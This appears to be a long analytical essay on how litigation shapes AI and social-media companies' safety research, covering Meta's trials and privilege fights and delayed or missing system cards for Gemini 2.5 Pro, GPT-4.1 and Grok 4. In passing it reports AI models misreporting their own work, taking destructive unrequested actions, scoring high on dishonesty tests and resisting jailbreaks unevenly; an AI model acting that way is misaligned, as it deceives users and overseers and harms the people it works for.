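On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block them from developing AI models. The groups rely heavily on executives' public statements, such as Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The companies did not immediately respond to CBS News. Plaintiffs can obtain such statements without discovery, and running fewer tests would not have prevented them.

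### Did OpenAI suffer for testing or for testing briefly?

Much of the damaging material about the GPT-4o launch exists because the tests were short and employees, dismayed by the schedule, went to a newspaper. With another month of testing, they would have had less to complain about, and the families' lawyers would have lost their most quotable evidence. Skipping the tests would hardly have been safer for OpenAI in court, since the same employees could have said that the company had tested nothing.

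The 73.5% figure is different because it came from better testing and greater openness. In 2025 OpenAI ran a more realistic test, included the older GPT-4o for comparison and published both results. The Raines now use GPT-4o's score as evidence against the company. They would not have had that number if OpenAI had kept the simple test or left GPT-4o out. A cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that the next system card should contain fewer comparisons with models still in use.

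But the score hurts OpenAI mainly because it came so late. If the company had run the longer conversations before May 2024, the records would have helped its defence if it had fixed the problems they revealed, but left it in a much worse position if it had launched anyway. The Raines don't yet know whether OpenAI found the weakness during its shortened tests and still released the model, or learned of it afterwards and kept selling the product, so they allege both.

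OpenAI's candour about the flattering update carries a similar risk. California has its own version of the federal rule that bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that the California rule does not apply to strict liability. Plaintiffs in San Francisco who claim that GPT-4o was defective might therefore be able to show a jury the improvements OpenAI made afterwards. A company that expects this has some reason to explain its mistakes less fully, even if it still corrects them.

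The test logs and messages from that week in May 2024, which the public has not seen, may matter more than the published records. They might show competent tests with clean results, which would support Held's statement. They might instead contain a warning that the Safety Advisory Group had no time to consider, which would help the plaintiffs more than the remark about the party.

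## Meta's research on harm to users and its use in court

The public has seen little of OpenAI's internal test records, but lawsuits have exposed much of Meta's research. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years paid researchers to study how its products affect users. An employee leaked some of their work in 2021, and the company then changed its rules for research. In 2026, juries in New Mexico and California saw internal documents about what Meta had known. The researchers mostly surveyed and interviewed users instead of testing AI models. But Meta had the same problem as an AI developer, because anything its staff learned about a danger could later become evidence that the company knew about it.

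### Haugen's leak

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Journal began publishing stories about them as "The Facebook Files" in September 2021, a month before the company renamed itself Meta. The best-known document was a 2019 slide about Instagram that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

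Facebook said the Journal had misrepresented the research. The figure applied only to girls who had already said they had body image problems, and some of the studies had as few as 40 participants. For 11 of the 12 problems the researchers asked about, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. These are fair points, and surveys in which teenagers judge the cause of their own unhappiness are weak evidence. The results gave the company a good reason to investigate further but did not prove that Instagram had harmed anyone.

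Within two weeks of the leak, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. A group of state attorneys general began an investigation, which led 29 states to sue in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in October 2021 that critics had taken the research out of context. He warned that other companies would conclude it was safer not to look if people attacked companies for studying their own effects. He promised that Facebook would keep doing the research.

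### What whistleblowers say happened to the research

Four years later, six current and former Meta researchers told Congress and two federal agencies that the company had kept doing research but let its lawyers control it. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, said Meta had repeatedly deleted or doctored findings about children's exposure to sexual harassment, grooming and violence, particularly in virtual reality. Two of the six testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025.

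One of them, Jason Sattizahn, worked at Meta for six years. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he said that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. They vetoed some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and let others continue only after researchers changed them to collect less incriminating material. They also ruled out certain analyses, told researchers how to word their reports, and decided who inside the company could read them. He said lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak.

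Sattizahn said, for example, that after one of his studies found that virtual reality had caused some users, particularly women, emotional and psychological harm, a lawyer told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected that the company would no longer be able to work out how to prevent the harm, the lawyer, by his account, replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

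The Washington Post published the whistleblowers' account the day before the hearing and described more of the new rules. Meta advised researchers to involve lawyers in sensitive work so that attorney-client privilege would protect their messages, and to avoid words such as "illegal" in their reports, much as General Motors had once coached its engineers on wording. Lawyers also told researchers not to collect data showing that children were using Meta's virtual reality headsets.

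The advice about wording has an innocent explanation. A researcher who calls something illegal may be wrong about the law, and a plaintiff's lawyer will still read the word to a jury. The advice about children is harder to defend. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law, restricts how companies collect data from children under 13, but it generally applies to a service for all ages only if the company actually knows that a user is a child. Negligence law also covers dangers that a company should have known about, so a company can gain more under the privacy law than under negligence law by not finding out which users are children. Meta seems to have had many users under 13. One senator, citing the whistleblowers' documents, said that 80 to 90% of the users in some virtual rooms were under ten.

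Meta denied the allegations. Its spokesperson Dani Lever called the evidence "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", as Sattizahn quotes her. The company disputed that lawyers could approve or reject research, and said lawyers never edited results. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Lever said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that privacy laws required it to delete information collected from such children without a parent's consent.

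Sattizahn disputes the last point. He says the deleted material came from an interview with a family, that the mother had consented, and that the researchers had recorded nothing that could identify the younger child. He accepts that Meta approved many studies and says the whistleblowers carried out a good number of them. The figure of 180 shows that Meta did not stop the research, but lawyers could have approved all 180 studies and still removed the most useful questions.

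Sattizahn also doesn't think outside researchers could fill the gap under Meta's existing programmes. In January 2024 Meta announced a pilot that would give academics Instagram data through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit. The center would choose the studies, but Meta kept the right to evaluate each request for data. Meta also withheld the posts and messages that users had seen, so researchers could study how much time a teenager spent on Instagram but not what the teenager saw there. Meta cited users' privacy, a real concern with teenagers' messages, though Sattizahn argues that secure facilities could address it.

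### The lawyers and the slide deck

Stronger evidence came out in August 2026, during the states' trial against Meta in Oakland, California. MLex (2026), a legal news service, describes an internal chat from 7 July 2023 among members of Instagram's well-being team. They were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, when a company lawyer began editing the slides, and at least five more lawyers soon joined her.

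According to the original slides, teenagers saw bullying, nudity, hate, and content about suicide and self-harm at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. The lawyers removed these figures. They also replaced a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media with one that they "care deeply" about it.

The team was unhappy. Francesco Fogu, a design director, wrote that the changes could affect the outcome of the discussion with Mosseri. A colleague guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She then pasted an instruction from an in-house lawyer to get the slides "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri or his head of product. Another colleague wrote that the purpose was to "avoid more facebook files".

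At trial Mosseri said, "This is all news to me." He said he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, and that legal review was meant to give executives the best information possible. Fogu testified that when the lawyers removed something from the beginning of the deck, the team made sure to include it later. He also said the meeting had led Instagram to create Teen Accounts, a set of protections for young users that it launched in 2024.

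The chat is better evidence than the whistleblowers' statements because employees wrote it at the time, without a lawsuit of their own in mind. However, the remark about a paper trail was a guess, and the instruction is second-hand. Meta could also argue that editing slides for an executive is different from editing research results. The chat still supports the central charge that lawyers removed findings about danger to children from a document because of who was going to read it.

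The Instagram case also weakens the argument that written warnings make companies safer, because fear of what a jury might later see seems to have led lawyers to intercept the warning. If Fogu is right that the figures remained at the back of the deck, the damage was small, but only because employees worked around the company's lawyers.

### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. San Jose Inside's *New Mexico Wins $375M Landmark Verdict Against Meta* reports that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The total was $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, according to *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social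 Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026).

The case was largely about adults who used Meta's apps to find and exploit children. San Jose Inside mentions no individual study but says the internal documents contained repeated warnings from Meta's employees and outside experts. The state used these documents, along with testimony from former employees, to prove that executives knew about the dangers while telling the public that the platforms were safe. The warnings therefore mattered more because they contradicted Meta's public statements than because they measured harm.

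The Los Angeles jury gave its verdict a day later, in a case about harm to one person. Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child, and that they had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Jurors found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and had failed to warn users of dangers they knew about. They awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, jurors also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", and added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70% of the total, or $4.2 million.

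The jurors heard about at least one formal study, Project Myst, for which Meta had surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said in his opening statement that the study had found that teenagers who had been through trauma or stress were more vulnerable to addiction, and that parental supervision made little difference. These findings helped him argue that Meta knew which children were at risk and answer the suggestion that parents could have dealt with the problem themselves.

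Other internal material was more informal. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a message that Kaley's lawyers put in evidence, in which an Instagram employee wrote "We're basically pushers". It also reproduces a post by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, about a 2015 internal review that found 4 million children on Instagram, despite Meta's rule against users under 13. A remark like the one about pushers has little scientific value, but a jury can understand it far more easily than a survey. Employees would still have sent each other such messages if Meta had cancelled its whole research programme.

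Meta said that teenagers' mental health was "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", while Google said YouTube was a streaming platform and not a social media site. One juror told reporters why the jury made the punitive award: "We wanted them to feel it," according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share of $4.2 million is unlikely to have had that effect, since the company takes in that much about every 11 minutes, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The number of similar claims matters much more. About 4,300 cases were pending in the federal proceeding alone by November 2026, and if each one cost Meta what Kaley's did, the total would be about $18 billion. Juries will differ, and many of those cases may fail, but the number of pending cases is why both sides treated a $6 million verdict as important.

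Meta was appealing both verdicts by mid-August, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026) reports. By then, a New Mexico judge had heard a second part of the state's case without a jury, added more than $500 million to the penalty, and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users.

### The states' trial ends in a settlement

The 29 states' case opened in Oakland on 18 August before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The jury was only advisory, so she would have made the final findings. The states accused Meta of designing its apps to addict children, hiding what it knew about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

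One of their main witnesses was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had long argued that Meta's safety tools did not work. Meta tried to exclude him because he had allegedly let his Signal chats with other insiders auto-delete after he was told to keep them. Gonzalez Rogers called this a "Hail Mary" to get rid of a strong witness and let him testify. Screening documents does less to protect a company when a former manager can describe their contents from memory.

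Meta settled on 26 August, the day after jurors saw the chat about Mosseri's slides. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $5 billion more if other large social media companies adopt similar protections, according to International Business Times' *Meta Settles State Lawsuits Over Facebook, Instagram Child Addiction Claims*. The deal includes 47 states, many of which had not been part of the trial, according to the Los Angeles Times. The settlement meant that Zuckerberg did not have to testify. The timing may be a coincidence, since lawyers are unlikely to have negotiated such a complicated agreement overnight.

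Meta continued to deny the allegations. Besides the money, it agreed to time limits and other protections for teenagers, and to an injunction against misleading statements about its safety features. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta must also hire an independent auditor, who will have "expansive access to information and resources" and can speak directly to the attorneys general. This could make it less useful for lawyers to edit a slide deck, because the auditor could ask for the original figures.

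### Whether privilege protected the research

Meta's advice to involve lawyers in research would have made sense for the company if courts had accepted that the resulting messages were privileged. Several judges have not accepted this, for different reasons, though another judge disagreed with them.

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C. ruled against Meta's attempt to take back documents it had already given to the District's attorney general, applying the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that there were four documents. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, Williams wrote that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" their research,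 specifically to reduce the company's potential liability. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

Williams found probable cause of fraud by Meta, which is enough to remove the privilege but is a much lower standard than she would need to find that Meta had committed fraud. She later refused to reconsider, according to Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against Meta.

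In January 2026, a federal judge in California who was overseeing discovery in the federal cases reached the opposite conclusion. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that the judge refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain documents about Meta's research on young users. The documents were probably the same ones, because the order's title refers to "Four Meta Documents".

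Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene before the case went further. The court refused on 16 July 2026 because Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supported Meta's request. That standard is hard to meet, and a court can refuse such a request without agreeing with the ruling. It therefore remains unsettled whether a lawyer who tells researchers to limit their findings is helping with a fraud.

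The Chamber has reason to worry about it. *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites an article for company lawyers titled "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Lawyers often give such advice, and most of it has nothing to do with fraud. If judges treated ordinary warnings about careless writing as evidence of a cover-up, companies might stop asking lawyers about safety problems, including whether the law requires them to warn someone. But Williams was describing advice to change the research itself.

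Gonzalez Rogers used a simpler argument for the chat about Mosseri's slides. A magistrate judge had let Meta withhold parts of it as privileged. MLex reports that she overruled him during the trial, despite vigorous protests from Meta's lawyer, because the lawyers in the chat had been giving business advice, not legal advice. On this reasoning the privilege never applied, so the states did not have to show any wrongdoing. Her ruling is probably the greater threat to companies that send research through lawyers, because a lawyer who rewrites a slide to make it less alarming is doing much the same job as a public relations manager.

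The ruling also led to a much wider review of Meta's privilege claims. In September the judge ordered the company to re-examine 300 documents after plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Atkins (2026), in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, describes one of their exhibits, hats for Instagram staff embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual abbreviation for attorney-client privilege. By October 170,000 documents were in dispute. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*, reports that the judge refused to let Meta check them with an AI tool and that the company agreed to a new review under an independent special master.

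On 13 November the plaintiffs asked for sanctions. They say Meta has conceded that it wrongly withheld or redacted about 93% of the documents it has reviewed so far, according to Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. They want the judge to tell the jury about this at the next trial, in February 2027. Meta's spokesperson called the motion a litigation tactic that inflated routine disputes, and its lawyers said they had acted in good faith. In an earlier filing, Meta said the documents it released after a voluntary review were a small fraction of the 2.4 million it had produced.

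The 93% figure comes from Meta's opponents and covers only some of the disputed documents, but Meta's privilege claims have been challenged before. In a separate antitrust case in 2022, the Federal Trade Commission said Meta had conceded that about half of a sample of its privilege claims were unfounded, according to Law & Crime's *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims*.

Even a weak privilege claim can help a company for a while by delaying disclosure. The states didn't read the whole chat about Mosseri's slides until three years after it took place, and the juries in Santa Fe and Los Angeles never saw it. The plaintiffs in the next trial received tens of thousands of documents only three months before it was due to start, more than a year and a half after the court's deadlines for handing them over. But if the judge grants the sanctions, the delay could harm Meta more than the documents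 would have.

### OpenAI's spreadsheet

OpenAI has already tried a similar defence. Authors and news publishers who are suing it in New York for using their work to train its models asked for internal messages, and OpenAI said the messages were privileged. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of its privilege claims on 1 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

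One of the documents was a spreadsheet of prompts and the answers OpenAI's models gave. Employees and lawyers compiled it after in-house counsel told staff to work on copyright compliance. Favro explains in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that Wang treated it as a business document because it had no privilege label or comments from lawyers, and because a lawyer's involvement in creating a document does not make it privileged.

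Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over some Slack messages about "model safety and training". In these, employees had considered ignoring legal advice and asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, without saying what the advice or the question was. OpenAI had set up one Slack channel specifically for legal advice, but Wang examined each message in it and found that several contained no legal advice. She upheld the privilege where a message repeated what a lawyer had advised.

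The part of the ruling about the spreadsheet matters most for safety testing. A red-teaming log is also a list of prompts and answers, so a court that followed Wang would probably not treat it as privileged just because a lawyer had asked for it. A separate rule protects material prepared for a particular lawsuit, so a company would have a stronger claim if its lawyers commissioned the tests for that purpose. But it would be hard to argue that tests had that purpose if the company runs them before every release and describes them in its system cards.

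OpenAI has also won a dispute over attorney-client privilege. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to disclose its lawyers' messages about deleting a collection of pirated books, because the messages might show that the company had wilfully infringed copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). A district judge later set that order aside (Law360, *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*). The two outcomes suggest that an AI company can keep its lawyers' discussions of a test result private but will usually have to disclose the result.

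### Do the verdicts punish research?

Zuckerberg's warning in 2021 is still the best statement of the argument that the trials discourage companies from studying harm. Plaintiffs used what Meta's own researchers had written, and they would have had less evidence against a rival that had never asked teenagers how they felt. On this view, an AI company that reads about the trials will run fewer evaluations, or at least keep the results vague.

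The opposing view is that the juries punished Meta for what it did with the research. The New Mexico case was about misleading the public, and the Los Angeles case was about careless design and a failure to warn. Without giving up any research, Meta could have avoided much of the New Mexico case by making more modest claims about safety, and much of the Los Angeles case by warning users and changing the product.

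The law behind each payment gives both sides something.

| Payment | What the law required about Meta's knowledge |
|---|---|
| $3 million in compensation, Los Angeles (shared with YouTube) | Meta knew or should have known of the danger |
| $3 million in punitive damages, Los Angeles (shared with YouTube) | Malice, oppression or fraud, with clear and convincing evidence |
| $375 million in penalties, New Mexico | Wilful violations |
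| Up to $17.1 billion, settlement with the states | Nothing, because the settlement came before any findings |

Meta would have owed the compensation in Los Angeles even if it had not known of the danger, as long as reasonable research would have revealed it. But the punitive damages and the New Mexico penalties depended on Meta's state of mind, and internal documents are usually the best evidence of that. Meta's research therefore made it more vulnerable to the larger of the two verdicts.

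The Los Angeles verdict also gives a rough idea of how much records can add to damages. Punitive damages doubled the award, whereas the example in the first section assumed that records would triple damages. If a company that knew owed 200 in damages instead of 300, testing and fixing would cost 5 + 0.2 × (40 + 40) = 21, against 20 for not testing. The company would still do slightly better by not testing, but a modest penalty for failing to test would reverse that.

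This calculation again assumes that a company which found a flaw and fixed most of it would pay punitive damages on the remaining harm. Both juries decided that Meta had known about the dangers and failed to do enough, so the verdicts don't show how they would have treated a company that acted promptly on its own research. Meta would say it did act promptly, and it can point to Teen Accounts, but it introduced them in 2024, three years after Haugen's leak.

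The timing also suggests that the verdicts didn't cause Meta to restrict its research. By the whistleblowers' account, the restrictions began within weeks of the leak, more than four years before any jury ruled. The employee in the 2023 chat mentioned the Facebook Files, a newspaper series. Bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits were apparently enough to make Meta's lawyers cautious, and only part of that pressure would go away if Meta won on appeal.

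A company's public statements may matter more in future than how much research it does. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about false statements on data privacy. That is far more than either jury awarded over harm to children. AI companies make many public claims about safety, and each one is a legal risk if an internal test contradicts it. A company can reduce that risk by publishing the bad result, though OpenAI's experience with the 73.5% score suggests that plaintiffs will use it to argue that the product was defective. Saying less about safety also reduces the risk of a deception claim, but it makes it easier to accuse the company of failing to warn, as happened in Los Angeles.

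## Safety reports published late or not at all

Meta's lawyers tried to limit what researchers wrote down. An AI company can also limit what outsiders read about its tests, without changing the tests, by publishing a system card late, leaving results out of it, or not publishing one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, drew complaints about such practices.

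Critics judged these releases by voluntary promises the companies had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and others promised to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the current state of the art. According to the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as publishing them was responsible. That October, Google also accepted a G7 code with a similar reporting duty. In Seoul in May 2024, a group that now included xAI promised to be open about their risk assessments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit. They promised to still share any withheld details with their home governments.

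### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. The company's announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called the model both "experimental" and Google's "most intelligent AI model". Developers and paying subscribers to the Gemini app could use it at once. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety.

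On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a model card was on its way. It published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave five automated safety scores, each as a change from an older Gemini model. It listed tests under Google's safety framework among the evaluations the company had run, but gave no results for them. Google said a separate report on dangerous capabilities would follow soon. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page card "meager".

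The missing results appeared in a later version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, about six weeks after customers began using the model. The model had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But it had reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity, a lower level that Google uses as an early warning. Google said future models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, and that it would test more often and speed up its safeguards.

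Google may not have finished these tests before the launch. It said in the May card that it tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it can assume that models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach those levels. Google could therefore launch a model before it finished testing it without breaking its own framework.

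The wording of the two cards also differs. In April Google wrote that it had carried out its evaluations, including the framework tests, "prior to release". In May it dropped those words and described the framework tests separately. This could be ordinary editing, but neither card gives the dates of the tests.

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It said it would publish a full technical report once per model family, after the final version became generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and a longer report followed later that month.

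Sixty British lawmakers accused Google in August of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI, an activist group. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model. Under Google's schedule, the full report was due only at general availability, although the company had already offered a preview widely, including to American college students.

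A model labelled experimental may also get no model card at all. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes that Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google had still tested the model, since it used the results for comparison in the May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers. Company spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

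The description was fair if "frontier" means the most capable models available. Two days later OpenAI released o3, with a system card, and o3 beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Google's May card lists scores of 66.3% for GPT-4.1 and 83.3% for o3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, so OpenAI probably kept it.

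But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred the websites GPT-4.1 built 80% of the time. The company had judged GPT-4o's catastrophic risks to be below the level at which it would withhold a model. As Kahn and Nolan point out, without a report outsiders could not tell whether the risks of the more capable GPT-4.1 were still below that level.

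A model counts as frontier only by comparison with other models, so if the best models improve quickly, a company can release a model more capable than any it had two years earlier without having to publish a report on it. The help that model could give someone building a weapon is the same whatever competitors have released.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that a weaker model adds little danger when everyone can use a stronger one, if the two have equally strong safeguards. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it scored 0.23, behind o3, on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), although it scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. A less capable model can therefore be easier to misuse in some ways. GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT until February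 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### Grok 4 and six weeks of silence

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025. Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level" during the demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, an earlier version of Grok had made antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

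xAI published no system card and gave no reason. It did not answer questions about whether a card existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. xAI hadn't publicly joined the White House commitments, but it had made the Seoul promise. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, complained that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, Futurism reported. Barak works for a competitor, but xAI could have answered him by publishing its results.

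xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On the text questions from a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer service and 71% in the consumer version, against 22.1% for human experts. xAI described biology as the area of highest concern. It cautioned that the tests measured knowledge, and that a high score did not necessarily mean more risk. It had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it concluded that the overall risk was low.

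The card covers the versions of Grok 4 available in August, but xAI did not say when it ran the tests or switched on the filters. The public may therefore have used a model with expert-level knowledge of virology and weaker protection until the filters were added. If the filters were in place at launch, xAI could easily have said so in July.

| Model | Released | First system card | Reason given | Promises that might apply |
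|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, with dangerous-capability results by 9 May | Full report only after general availability | White House, G7 and Seoul |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | Not a frontier model | White House and Seoul, if the model counted as frontier |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August | None | Seoul |

### What a missing report proves

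A company that publishes no safety report may still have run its tests. Bankston said Google's first model card might have been thin because Google had not finished testing, or because it had finished and decided to hold back the results until the full release. In April 2025, outsiders could not tell which was true.

A missing report is still some evidence of poor testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies test 80% of new models properly, and publish reports on release day for 75% of those models and 25% of the rest. Out of 100 releases, 20 properly tested models and 15 poorly tested ones would then come out without a report. The chance that a model was poorly tested rises from 20% to 15/35, or about 43%, when its report is missing. That is a good reason to ask questions, but the company still more likely than not tested the model properly. If a company delays every report as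 a matter of policy, outsiders can't infer anything about a particular model from its missing report.

Publishing a model card lets other people check a company's safety tests, though it doesn't prove that the tests were good. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, with the framework xAI had published a week earlier. The framework set a limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty, and the model scored 71.9%. xAI argued in the card that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Because xAI published the card, people outside the company could dispute that judgement.

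The British lawmakers asked Google for the exact dates of testing and the names of the outside testers. Publishing this information would settle many of these arguments and let readers see whether Google had its results before the launch. It would reveal little about how Google built the model.

### Who publishes on release day now

OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish a system card with each major model, and some of what they publish is unflattering. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, released in 2026, said the model had claimed to have done work it had not and had taken destructive actions that users had not asked for, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*.

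Google has improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025, its *Gemini 2.5* update said that because the company was "defining the frontier" with Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode, it was taking extra time for safety tests. OpenAI had published no report on GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Google's cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are dated the day each model launched, 18 November 2025 and 19 February 2026, and Google DeepMind also published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's most serious risks.

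It is hard to tell from Google's own list whether it published its model cards on time, though, because the list gives only the latest date for each card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025 and does not show that the model came out in March. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September 2026. Its card is dated 13 October, which could be the date of its first publication or of a revision.

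xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has been inconsistent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Grok 4.5 then came out in July without a card, and Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, also without one, according to Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026). The company may have published cards later, as it did for Grok 4. But since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so a delay may now be illegal as well as a broken promise.

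### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had published a system card for the model, but the group said the company had not followed its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to do.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on such models, against dangers such as deception and sabotage by the model. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex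 lacked it. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, but said its experts and Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the result.

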